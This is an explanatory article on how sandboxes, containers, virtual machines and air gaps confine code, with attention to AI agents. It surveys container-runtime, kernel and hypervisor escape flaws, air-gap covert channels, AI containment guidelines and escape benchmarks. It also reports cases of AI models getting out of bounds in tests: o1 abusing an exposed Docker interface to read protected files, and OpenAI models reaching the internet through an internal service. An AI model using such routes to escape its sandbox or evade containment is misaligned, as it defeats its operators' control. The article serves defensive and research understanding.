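# Hypervisor Escapes, Air-Gap Covert Channels and the Containment of AI Agents

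## What sandboxes and air gaps are meant to stop

A sandbox is an environment built to limit what the code running in it can reach. Web browsers run pages in sandboxes, cloud companies run their customers' software in them, and AI developers use them to run the commands that their models write. An air gap is the absence of a network connection between a computer and less trusted systems. Armed forces, stock exchanges and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps for their most sensitive machines. Both barriers are meant to keep untrusted code away from other systems and to keep secrets in. For an AI company, those secrets include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

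In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how to stop a running program from passing on the information it handles. Blocking the obvious routes, such as files that other programs can read, was not enough, because a program that charges for its services could hide a message in the amount of the bill. Lampson coined the term covert channel, which now means a deliberate transfer of data between a cooperating sender and receiver through something not meant for communication. Lampson advised listing every channel and blocking each one, but doubted that anyone could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

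### From the process to the room

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. When an agent writes a script and its operator's system runs it, a series of boundaries determines how much the script can reach.

The running script is a process, and the boundary around it is enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and permissions. With help from the processor, the kernel gives the process its own area of memory and prevents it from accessing other processes' memory. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, the process has to send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses according to the user account's permissions. On an ordinary computer, the process can still reach every file the account can open and whatever network the machine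 is on.

A container restricts the view further. It is a group of processes that typically has its own file tree, list of running programs and network address. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards agency by Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), explains that a container holds only the application and the libraries it requires. Every other operating-system function comes from the kernel of the machine underneath, so the script still sends its requests to the software that controls the whole machine. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry in a threat catalogue kept by an American non-profit, lists what malicious code in a container may try to exploit: flaws in system calls and in the container-management software, excessive permissions on shared resources, and other misconfigurations. The attack surface is all the code and connections that untrusted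 code can reach and try to abuse. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend shrinking it with lists of permitted and prohibited system calls for each container.

A virtual machine (VM) adds a second kernel because it is a simulated computer with its own operating system. That system is called the guest, and the real machine is the host. Software called the hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, using processor features that hold the guest's kernel at a lower level of authority. If the script took over the guest's kernel completely, it would control only the simulated computer. It could still send requests to the hypervisor and to the simulated disks and network cards, which a component called the virtual machine monitor provides. The guest also shares physical parts, such as the processor's fast memory, with other virtual machines on the host.

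A microVM is a virtual machine designed with very few emulated devices to limit the code exposed to the guest. The biggest companies that run AI models for customers typically use microVMs or a comparably strong barrier, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Much open-source agent software instead relies on standard containers because they are fast and compatible.

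Code that escapes a virtual machine reaches the host, where only the host's own accounts and permissions can restrict it, and the flaw that let it out may have defeated those too. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's version of a MITRE entry, an intruder on the host may then get into its other containers and virtual machines, install something that survives a restart, or move on to other machines.

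Those other machines sit on an internal network, along with storage servers, logging systems and local copies of public software. Firewalls protect this network by passing or dropping traffic according to rules, and each service may also require a password or key. A container or virtual machine often has its own network connection, so the script may be able to reach an internal server without touching the host, which means these boundaries are not strictly nested.

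More firewalls separate the internal network from the internet, often with a proxy, a server that forwards approved requests and refuses the rest. Security engineers use "egress" to mean both data leaving a protected environment and the route it takes. Blocking all egress is awkward because an agent that writes software usually needs to install other people's software first, and some server has to fetch it.

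If the operator cuts the internal network off from the internet, the room is the last boundary. A common definition of an air gap requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data cross between them only by hand. A machine with no cables may still have a working radio, and *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a post on the mailing list of the industry group that sets rules for web certificates, replies to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly" for that reason. Even without a radio, the script still controls fans, indicator lights, screens and processors, which give off sound, light, heat and radio waves. Only distance, shielding and rules about who may bring a phone into the room keep a receiver from picking these up.

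### Why AI agents are an unusual case

Much of computer security aims to stop an attacker from running any code on the target. An AI agent's operator lets it run code, and Marchand and colleagues observe that this access is granted "by design rather than obtained through exploitation". The remaining question is whether the agent can escape its containment.

Cloud companies have long been in a similar position, since they rent virtual machines to strangers. Agents differ in that nobody can say in advance what they will try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, writes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that evaluators can't easily predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be with them, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. The tools an agent needs for its work are also much the same ones a person would want for an escape.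 In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) says that an operator who wants full use of an agent has to let it download, build and debug software, do research and start services.

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's testing framework, a program outside the sandbox receives the model's requests, sends the commands in and collects the results. An escape therefore widens what the model's commands can affect, but does not by itself move the model's weights. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use injection attacks from inside the sandbox to reach the controlling program.

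*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) was an early attempt to work out how to build such barriers for AI from ordinary security tools. It expanded on the trio's earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), and considered a hypothetical system with at least human-level intelligence. Others had already studied whether such a system could talk its keepers into releasing it, but the paper found "essentially no work" on stopping it from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. It divided the task into seven parts: working out the threat, trading security against usability, choosing mechanisms, controlling sensitive information, managing human error and manipulation, setting tripwires that shut the system down, and preventing one broken part from bringing down the rest.

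Babcock and colleagues' most useful idea here is to grade containment by the burden it imposes. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient enough that researchers will adopt it. Medium containment adds modest overheads, such as constant outside supervision or specialised hardware. Heavy containment should hold against a superintelligent system but gives up most of the system's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a small number of yes-or-no questions. The containers and virtual machines in which companies now run agents are light containment, which they thought unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence but worth having against weaker systems.

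They were pessimistic because every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked up in the public catalogue of software flaws had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also worried about graphics processors, on which AI work depends, because the driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. They did not consider an air gap sufficient either, since disconnecting a laboratory from the internet does not stop the system inside from falsifying its own tests, disabling the monitoring or altering the hardware. They proposed stacking several different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the next, and adding alarms that go off when the inner barriers break.

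Babcock and colleagues cited some writers who considered containment hopeless, including the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They largely accepted that point and made a smaller claim that is easier to defend, that containment would let researchers test systems safely while working on making them trustworthy.

### Three outcomes under one word

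News reports, and sometimes researchers, use "escape" for events that have little in common technically.

An escape, in the strict sense, means gaining the ability to run code or to read or write data outside the container or virtual machine. MITRE's *Escape to Host*, the standard reference entry, describes it as breaking out to gain access to the underlying host. In the container experiments by Marchand and colleagues, an agent had to read a file on the host that no process in the container could reach to count as escaping. The agents had an internet connection from the start, so getting online did not count.

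An agent can also reach the internet without escaping its container or virtual machine, if a permitted service relays traffic that its operators never meant it to relay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got online during a test through an internal service for installing software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Operators can address this failure by changing the network rules and the service itself, but a better hypervisor would not help.

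Air-gap covert channels carry data out without a network, as sound, light, heat or radio. They don't require a flaw in the hypervisor or the firewall.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), a news story from October 2026, reflects a common confusion between sending data out of a sandbox and escaping to the host. It reported on a flaw that the startup AIR had found in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. The flaw let code send data to destinations that the operator had not approved, which is serious for anyone who keeps secrets in such a sandbox, but it gave no access to the host. People who build test environments already distinguish between network and host isolation. AISI's sandboxing protocol rates isolation separately for tools, host and network, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lets users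 of its testing platform allow internet access to named sites while the sandbox stays at its strictest setting.

### What an air-gap channel needs

A covert channel across an air gap has four requirements, and it fails if any one of them is missing.

Malicious code must already be running on the isolated machine. Someone has to bring it in, perhaps on a USB drive or inside equipment tampered with before delivery. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, states categorically in *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* that no air-gap attack works without this initial foothold. An AI agent on an isolated machine would again be an odd case, since its operator supplies the foothold.

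The machine must also have a component that emits a signal software can vary. Nearly every computer has several, although some methods don't work on a machine without speakers, for example. The attacker also needs a receiver within range that they control or can collect data from, such as a neighbouring computer with an internet connection, a visitor's phone, or a camera or radio set up for the purpose. Depending on the signal, the receiver could be at the next desk or on the far side of a window.

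The fourth requirement is time. A channel's bit rate is the number of bits (ones or zeros) it carries each second. At 10 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 26 seconds to send. A one-megabyte photograph, which is eight million bits, takes more than nine days, during which the receiver has to stay in range and the transfer has to go unnoticed. Noise makes the transfer even longer, because the sender must repeat or pad the data to correct errors. A slow channel can therefore be dangerous for a password but nearly useless for a large file.

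A side channel is an unintended leak that an observer exploits without the sender's cooperation, which a covert channel requires. For example, an eavesdropper can reconstruct the picture on a screen from the radio waves the screen emits. Both kinds of channel also exist inside a single computer, between virtual machines that share a processor.

### How the evidence is biased

Most of what the public knows about broken sandboxes comes from flaws that somebody found and chose to disclose. Each of these flaws usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Counting entries is an unreliable way to judge how insecure a product is, because a product that many researchers examine will collect more entries than an equally weak one that nobody examines. The catalogue also omits flaws that an intelligence service or a criminal group keeps secret.

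Defenders who track only official security notices can miss usable flaws that are already public. When Dinaburg set an OpenAI model the task of breaking out of a virtual machine, some of the bugs it used on a fully updated system had not yet reached the people who package the software, or nobody had classified them as security bugs.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the experiments by Marchand and colleagues, reports that every successful breakout exploited a previously disclosed vulnerability. The experimenters had built every task around a known type of flaw to compare models on a fixed set of problems. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether agents can find zero-days, which are flaws that had no fix when someone found or used them.

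Published research on air gaps mostly makes covert channels look more practical than anyone has shown them to be. Nearly all the published channels, including a long series from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, are laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers installed the sending software themselves and placed the receiver where they liked. These demonstrations show that a signal can cross a certain distance at a certain rate, but not that anyone has stolen anything that way. The lack of known thefts is also weak evidence that none have happened, because a channel that carries no network traffic leaves nothing in the network logs, and the organisations with the most to lose seldom publish what they find.

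## Escapes from containers

Every container on a machine sends its system calls to the same kernel, which also enforces the limits that keep the containers apart. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a mistake in the code behind any of them may let an attacker escape from a container. An attacker who runs code in the kernel can switch off the container's restrictions, as Reeves, Tian and colleagues explain in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*. A kernel flaw that works from one container will often work from the others too, and whoever uses it may be able to read or change everything on the machine.

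The same flaw inside a virtual machine would give an attacker control of only the guest. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a review of about 120 papers on cloud security, treats the shared kernel as a basic limitation of containers. Patches fix individual flaws, but containers still share the kernel afterward.

An operator can block attacks on some kernel flaws from inside a container by denying it the system calls or administrator powers they need. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), which drew on a collection of 223 exploits, found that these controls did more to stop attackers from raising their privileges than the features that give a container its separate view of the machine. Eleven exploits still broke the isolation and gained higher privileges. The controls also depend on one another, so a weak one can undermine the rest.

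Containers also fail outside the kernel. *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, ACM Computing Surveys, 2025) catalogued more than 200 weaknesses in five layers: the hardware, the host's kernel, the runtime software that starts and runs containers, the orchestration software that manages them across many machines, and the applications inside. Sroor, Das and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers*, report that the survey distinguishes 47 categories of weakness and 11 routes of attack, and concentrates on clouds where many customers share machines. The most frequent kinds include container escapes, privilege escalation, flaws in the runtime software, and tampering with images, the packaged files from which containers start. These overlap, since privilege escalation is often a step in an escape, so the total number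 of weaknesses is a poor guide to how many separate ways out exist.

The five layers also do not matter equally for escaping a container. Marchand and colleagues based their escape tasks on the survey's layers but left out application flaws, which depend on whatever program the operator runs, and hardware leaks, which need specialised equipment. The remaining weaknesses come from the operator's settings, the software that starts containers, or the kernel.

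### Misconfiguration

Docker, the best-known software for building and running containers, has a single setting, called privileged mode, that removes most of a container's isolation. It exists for programs that need direct control of devices, but developers also turn it on when a program fails and they don't want to find out which permission is missing. Code in a privileged container can do nearly anything to the machine that the machine's administrator can.

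A second common mistake is exposing a management interface. Docker's interface accepts commands to start and configure containers, and anyone who can send those commands effectively controls the host. Operators sometimes leave the interface open to the network, or make it available inside a container so that software there can start other containers. During a hacking test in 2024, OpenAI's model o1 found a misconfigured Docker interface on the test's host and used it to read protected files, according to Marchand and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's documentation.

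Shared folders are a subtler risk. A container often needs to exchange files with the host, so the operator makes one of the host's folders visible inside it. If the container can write to that folder, and the folder holds settings or programs the host relies on, code in the container can change how the host behaves.

Tasks built on these mistakes were among the easiest in SandboxEscapeBench, the set of escape tests by Marchand and colleagues, who estimated that a security professional would need less than half an hour for each. Misconfigurations are also hard to count, because the software is working as designed and they seldom get a CVE number. No vendor can patch them for everyone, so each one lasts until somebody at the organisation notices it. Sroor and colleagues describe an earlier study of 92 open-source software repositories that identified 11 categories of security misconfiguration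 in the use of Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software.

Intruders have reason to look for such mistakes. According to Kaspersky's research site Securelist, they rarely stop at one container and often want the whole Kubernetes cluster or the system that stores its passwords and keys.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

A separate program, usually with administrator rights on the host, must set up a container's files, apply its limits and start the process inside it. Docker and many other container products use runc for this. While runc still has authority over the host, it handles files that an attacker may have prepared.

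*Investigating Escape Vulnerabilities in Container Runtimes*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, examined 28 container runtime flaws using the public exploit for each. Escape was the most common result, occurring in 46% of cases. The thesis traced nine escape exploits to the same underlying cause, a host component that had leaked into the container.

CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runc, became public in February 2019, and the maintainers released a fix at the same time. The researchers Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski had found that runc mishandled references to open files, which let code in a container gain root (administrator) control of the host. According to the security vendor Aikido, the flaw affected Docker before version 18.09.2, and breakouts through runc and Docker have led to attacks.

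In January 2024 runc's maintainers fixed another mishandled file reference, CVE-2024-21626, which had been in the code for about three years. It had again made part of the host's file system accessible from inside the container. Rory McNamara found the flaw while working at the security company Snyk.

Three more flaws followed in November 2025. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, rated all three high in severity and warned that each could lead to a full breakout. Companies that ship runc received the advisory on 16 October, almost three weeks before the public, so they could prepare updates. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), the security notice for one widely used version of Linux, credits Lei Wang and Li Fubang with finding two of the flaws, and Li Fubang and Tõnis Tiigi with finding the third. All three involved mishandled paths to special system files. The third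 existed because the developers had not completely fixed a separate flaw from 2019, so part of that earlier problem stayed open for six years.

Ubuntu's update then introduced new faults into two of its runc packages, and Ubuntu did not release a corrected version until 24 November, according to its second notice. Experiences like this make operators reluctant to install security updates the day they appear, even when waiting leaves every container they run open to a known escape.

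AI systems add another piece of privileged software, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a container cannot use a GPU without access to the host's devices and driver files. The toolkit provides that access by bringing parts of the host into the container, which the Purdue thesis identified as the cause of the escapes it studied.

The toolkit had a serious flaw in 2024, CVE-2024-0132. *NVIDIAScape: Breaking Container Isolation*, a report posted on a personal website, classes it as a timing error, in which something can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the flaw, and NVIDIA released a fix that September. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in early 2025 under the number CVE-2025-23359.

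Wiz then found a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in how the toolkit handled programs that run while a container starts. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. An attacker needed only a malicious container image to gain root access to the host, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*. Wiz demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin that May and won $30,000, but NVIDIA did not announce a patch until July, according to *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, a news story that a user reposted on a security forum.

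This flaw was especially serious for AI companies because many cloud services use the toolkit to run different customers' containers on shared GPU machines. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* lists proprietary AI models among the data at risk. A customer could in principle have rented a container, escaped from it and read another customer's model. There is no sign that anyone did so before the fix. The assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* recorded no known exploitation as of 18 July 2025.

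### Kernel flaws

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and all processes on the machine share them. Four of the best-known kernel flaws of the past decade let an ordinary user alter a copy they were only allowed to read. An attacker can use any of the four to become root on an ordinary machine. The flaws also endanger containers, because containers on the same machine share a kernel and therefore its copies of files.

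Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a timing error in the kernel's memory management. It had existed for nine years when the developer Phil Oester discovered it in 2016, after an attacker used it against a server he ran. The kernel's developers fixed it that October. It remained a standard example for years, and *Securing 3rd Party App Integration in Docker-based Cloud Software Ecosystems* (2024) uses it to show how a kernel exploit can let an attacker escape a container.

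The programmer Max Kellermann found Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) in 2022, according to vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. The flaw dated from 2020 and was an error in how the kernel handled pipes, which pass data from one program to another. Kellermann reported it in February, and corrected kernels came out within days, before he described it publicly. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws that April.

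The Copy Fail vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431) had been in the kernel since 2017 and affected most versions of Linux, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it using AI-assisted analysis. The kernel's security team learned of it on 23 March 2026, and the developers added a fix to the main source code on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*.

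Correcting an almost nine-year-old flaw in nine days is fast. But a correction in the main source code does not protect a server until the supplier of its Linux version has packaged it and the operator has installed it, which usually requires a restart. Copy Fail had no CVE number until 22 April and became public on 29 April. For the four weeks before it became public, anyone who read the kernel's code changes could have worked out the flaw from the correction, while most operators had no warning that they needed the update. Dinaburg's agent benefited from a similar delay when it used public bugs that nobody had yet classed as security problems.

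UCLA noted that a reliable exploit appeared within 24 hours of the announcement. On 1 May, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that the flaw affected cloud systems and Kubernetes, and CISA listed it as exploited the same day, according to a timeline by the security vendor Centripetal. Operators who waited for the public announcement had about two days to respond before CISA's listing.

Dirty Frag, which combined two flaws in the Linux kernel's networking code, left even less time for patching. The unsigned security advisory *Dirty Frag* dates one flaw to January 2017 and the other to June 2023. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had planned to hold back the details, but after a leak he consulted the Linux distributors' security list and published the complete exploit early, before any distributor had shipped a corrected kernel.

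The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) reported that most versions of Linux still had no official patch on 8 May. The university advised administrators to switch off three optional parts of the kernel if they could do without them, and warned that the exploit worked reliably, did not crash the machine and could also be used from containers. Five days later it told them to leave those parts off even after patching, because a variant called Fragnesia could get around the first fix.

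Copy Fail and Dirty Frag became public within about ten days of each other. An operator who ran untrusted code in ordinary containers during that time could have configured everything correctly, kept runc up to date and still been exposed. Operators who knew which kernel features were affected could reduce the risk by turning them off, provided their software didn't need them.

### When a container is enough

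The British government's *Cloud Security Guidance*, issued in 2014 by CESG, a predecessor of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats separation between customers as a basic requirement of any cloud service and describes the hypervisor as the usual way to provide it. On this view, containers can supplement the hypervisor as a boundary between customers but should not replace it.

Microsoft takes the same position on Windows, which offers both containers that share the host's kernel and containers that each run behind a hypervisor. The company considers only the second kind a security boundary, according to its statement in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022). Linux remedies such as microVMs and gVisor likewise put another layer between untrusted code and the host's kernel.

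The case for plain containers rests on their efficiency and on who wrote the code they run. Containers use less memory and processor time than virtual machines because they share the host's operating system, as Sroor and colleagues note, and an organisation with a hundred containers on one machine has one kernel to maintain instead of a hundred. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, accepts that containers may not provide full security isolation but says they keep tasks separate. It suggests grouping work that needs the same level of security on the same machines, so that an escape exposes only work of similar sensitivity.

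That arrangement is reasonable for a company that runs its own reviewed programs. Copy Fail is useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine, and a payroll program won't exploit it unless an intruder takes over the program first. The container still limits the damage from an ordinary bug, such as a script that deletes the wrong files. An AI agent writes new code as it works, often after reading web pages and installing packages from strangers, and its operator cannot review all of that code before it runs. Grouping by trust would put the agent with the untrusted work, on a machine or virtual machine that holds no one else's data.

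## Escapes from virtual machines through emulated devices

To escape, an agent that has taken over the kernel of its virtual machine must still exploit a bug in the host software that handles the guest's requests. In most of the best-known escapes, the bug was in the part that emulates hardware.

### Why a virtual machine needs imitation hardware

An ordinary operating system needs something that behaves like a disk to start, and it is of little use without a network card and a display. Dozens of virtual machines may share one server, so they can't each control the real hardware. A program on the host imitates a separate set of devices for each virtual machine. With KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that program is usually QEMU, an open-source emulator. In VMware's ESXi, a hypervisor installed directly on servers, a separate process called VMX does much of this work for each virtual machine.

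When a program in the guest opens a file, the guest's kernel calls its disk driver, which writes a request to what should be a disk controller. The request specifies where the data starts, how much to read and where in memory to put it. There is no real controller, so the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which passes the request to the emulator. The emulator works out what a real controller would have done, reads the data from a file on the host that stands in for the disk, copies it into the guest's memory and lets the guest continue. Emulated network cards and displays work in broadly the same way.

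The guest chooses every value in a request to an emulated device. A normal driver supplies sensible values, but an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can send any values, in combinations and orders that no real driver would produce. An emulator that uses an incorrect length without checking it may write past the end of its buffer and corrupt its own memory on the host. In the worst case, this lets the attacker run code on the host.

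In *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013) attribute much of the vulnerability of device emulation to the variety of devices emulated. A normal QEMU installation can emulate many types of device and several models of each, which takes a lot of code that must handle many cases correctly. Much of this code emulates old hardware, because most operating systems already have drivers for it. Emulators are also typically written in C or C++, with rich data structures that give an attacker more to corrupt. By contrast, the code that handles the switch from guest to hypervisor mostly deals with fixed-size fields, and errors there seldom did worse than crash a machine.

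Some virtual devices use a simpler, faster interface instead of copying a real product, and the guest's driver is written for a virtual machine. This is called paravirtualization. It removes some of the old code, but the host still has to process whatever the guest sends. Perez-Botero and colleagues found that the resulting flaws were very similar to those in fully emulated devices.

How much an attacker gains depends on where the emulator runs. Under KVM, each guest and its emulator share one process, which the host's kernel can restrict like any other. ESXi runs VMX in its own sandbox, so an attacker who takes over VMX needs another flaw to control the whole host. Xen, another open-source hypervisor, traditionally kept its device code in a privileged virtual machine that also manages all the others, which made that code a more valuable target.

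### From shared folders to ESXi

The security blog Insinuator listed seven guest-to-host flaws from 2007 to 2012, and only two involved the hypervisor's basic work of scheduling and isolating guests. The other five were in extra functions and interfaces. Insinuator warned against reading much into so small a sample, but later escapes have mostly followed the same pattern.

| Year | Target | Component and error | Outcome |
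|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | VMware | Shared folders: poorly checked file paths | Code in the guest could reach host files outside the shared folder |
| 2009 | VMware ("Cloudburst") | Virtual graphics: missing access checks | Kostya Kortchinsky demonstrated an escape |
| 2011 | KVM ("Virtunoid") | QEMU's handling of removed devices: use of memory after its release | Nelson Elhage demonstrated an escape |
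| 2015 | Xen, KVM and other QEMU users ("VENOM") | Virtual floppy disk controller: buffer overflow | Jason Geffner reported it; no known attacks |
| 2017 | VMware Workstation, at Pwn2Own | Virtual graphics and USB controller: memory errors | Two teams escaped, for $105,000 and $100,000 |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi, at Pwn2Own Berlin | Integer overflows, one in a virtual network card | Two successes, for $150,000 and $112,500 |
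| 2026 | VMware ESXi, at Pwn2Own Berlin | Memory corruption, component not announced | One success, for $200,000; one failed attempt |

VENOM is the standard example of a vulnerability in old code. The faulty floppy controller had been in QEMU since 2004. By 2015 hardly anyone needed a floppy drive in a virtual machine, but many products still added one by default. On some systems, a separate bug kept the controller's code active even after an administrator had removed the drive, so those systems remained vulnerable.

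At Pwn2Own, researchers attack up-to-date products for prize money, and the organisers report the flaws to the vendors. The first VMware escapes there, in 2017, were from Workstation, a product for desktop computers. One team, from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, started with a web page open in the guest's browser, took over the guest's Windows kernel and then reached the host. This demonstration was more complete than most, which start with the attacker already in control of the guest.

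No contestant successfully attacked ESXi until 2025. Childs (2025) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* that on the second day Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore company STAR Labs escaped from it using a single integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for its allotted space and wraps round to a wrong value. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), the organisers' report on the third day, records a second successful attack on ESXi, by Corentin Bayet of Reverse Tactics. Bayet used two flaws, one of which matched an earlier entry, and received $112,500. The French company Synacktiv won $80,000 for an attack on Workstation.

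Wiz's escape from the NVIDIA Container Toolkit earned $30,000 at the same event. The organisers set prizes in advance, so the gap between prizes is only a rough guide to difficulty. It presumably reflects both how difficult they expected each target to be and how many customers depend on it.

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that Thach exploited ESXi again. The $200,000 award included an add-on for running code across the boundary between customers, the outcome cloud companies most want to prevent. A contestant from Summoning Team also tried ESXi but couldn't get the exploit working in the time allowed. Contestants prepare for weeks or months and have only a short time on stage, so a failure like that is weak evidence that the product resisted the attack.

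A patch corrects one mistake in a component but leaves the rest of its code unchanged, and new flaws have been found in components that were attacked before. Thach's 2025 attack exploited VMXNET3, a paravirtualized network card. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0007* (2026), an advisory from VMware's owner, describes another integer overflow in VMXNET3, this time affecting Workstation and its Mac counterpart, Fusion. The advisory also covers a second flaw, which SC Media's *Broadcom patches critical VMware Workstation and Fusion VM escape vulnerabilities* (2026) places in the system for exchanging files between guest and host. Shared folders were also the weak point in 2007. The virtual USB controller, which one of the 2017 teams attacked, had a new critical flaw in November 2026, according to Security NEXT's *「ESX」「vCenter」などVMware製品に23件の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report.

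Perez-Botero and colleagues therefore advised vendors to maintain a small set of secure drivers instead of many overlapping ones. MicroVM software such as Amazon's Firecracker takes a similar approach.

### Counting the flaws

Perez-Botero and colleagues searched four databases for every flaw reported in Xen and KVM up to July 2012 and sorted them by the part of the hypervisor involved. *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data*, by Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues at NIST (2019), repeats the analysis with flaws from 2016 and 2017, using nearly the same categories.

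| Part of the hypervisor | Xen, to July 2012 | KVM, to July 2012 | Xen, 2016–2017 | KVM, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual devices and networking | 20 | 15 | 24 | 4 |
| Memory management in software | 4 | 2 | 34 | 5 |
| Virtual processors | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| All reported flaws | 59 | 38 | 83 | 20 |

In the earlier count, virtual devices were the largest group for both hypervisors, with more than a third of the flaws. A guest could trigger about two-thirds or more of all the flaws, and an ordinary program without control of the guest's kernel could trigger over a third of them.

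The NIST count fits the usual account less well, because memory management had overtaken virtual devices as a source of vulnerabilities in both hypervisors, by a wide margin in Xen. Chandramouli and colleagues attribute this to the complex code Xen used to imitate memory hardware for paravirtualized guests. Processors can now do much of that work, so the Xen figure partly reflects a particular design. Still, that figure and the serious KVM flaws in 2026 are good reasons not to treat the rest of a hypervisor as safe.

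The method may also have undercounted device flaws. NIST searched its database for the words "Xen" and "KVM", so it would have missed an entry that named only QEMU, even if thousands of KVM systems used the faulty device. With only 20 KVM flaws in the sample, a few missing entries could have changed the order.

Neither study counted escapes. In the NIST sample, 48 of the Xen flaws and 17 of the KVM flaws could crash or stall a machine, which is a nuisance for a cloud company but doesn't let a guest escape. Only eight Xen flaws and two KVM flaws were listed under arbitrary code execution. Some of the 36 flaws classed as privilege escalation would also have let a guest take over the host, so there were more than ten escape routes, but far fewer than the totals in the table suggest.

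VMware and Microsoft's Hyper-V are missing from both counts. In 2013 VMware was the main hypervisor in about half of data centres, but Perez-Botero and colleagues left it out because outsiders knew too little about its internals. They found only three catalogue entries for Hyper-V. Insinuator had also noted that Hyper-V was the only major hypervisor without a known breakout, and raised the possibility that Microsoft had learned from earlier security failures. Researchers later found guest-to-host flaws in Hyper-V too, including a critical one in its virtual network switch in 2021, so its clean record was at least partly due to how few people had looked for them.

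### Flaws that attackers found first

On 4 March 2025, Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) disclosed three VMware flaws that attackers had apparently already used. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported them. The most serious, CVE-2025-22224, was a timing error in a virtual device for fast communication between guest and host. CVE-2025-22226, a flaw in the file-sharing system, let a guest read memory it shouldn't, and CVE-2025-22225 let code in the VMX process write to the host's kernel. Broadcom offered patches but no workaround, and did not describe the attacks.

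None of the three would get an intruder into a company from the internet. The security firm Rapid7 (2025) stressed that an attacker first needed privileged access to a virtual machine on the affected hypervisor. That is a real obstacle for attackers if a company runs only its own servers, but a cloud customer already has administrator rights in a rented machine, and an AI agent often has them too.

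*The Great VM Escape*, published by the security company Huntress in January 2026, gives the first detailed public account of an attack that probably used these flaws. Huntress was defending an organisation that intruders had entered in December 2025, most likely through a compromised remote-access (VPN) device. The intruders took over an administrator account for its Windows network. From one of the network's main servers, a virtual machine, they launched a set of tools for escaping to ESXi and began collecting files to steal. Huntress stopped the intrusion and thinks it might have ended in ransomware.

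The toolkit worked on 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. The software's layout in memory differs between builds, so supporting that many takes a lot of work, which suggests a developer with money and time. Folder names left in the files included simplified Chinese. They also included dates in November 2023 and February 2024, which suggest that somebody was working on the escape more than a year before the flaws became public. The dates are easy to fake, however, and don't prove that the finished exploit worked by then. The instructions were in English, so the developer may have meant to sell the toolkit.

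Two points in the case are less certain than the headlines implied. Huntress inferred with "moderate confidence" from the toolkit's behaviour that it used the three March 2025 flaws. It is also unclear how far the attackers got. Huntress concludes that they gained full control of the hypervisor, while SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) says only that they attempted the exploit.

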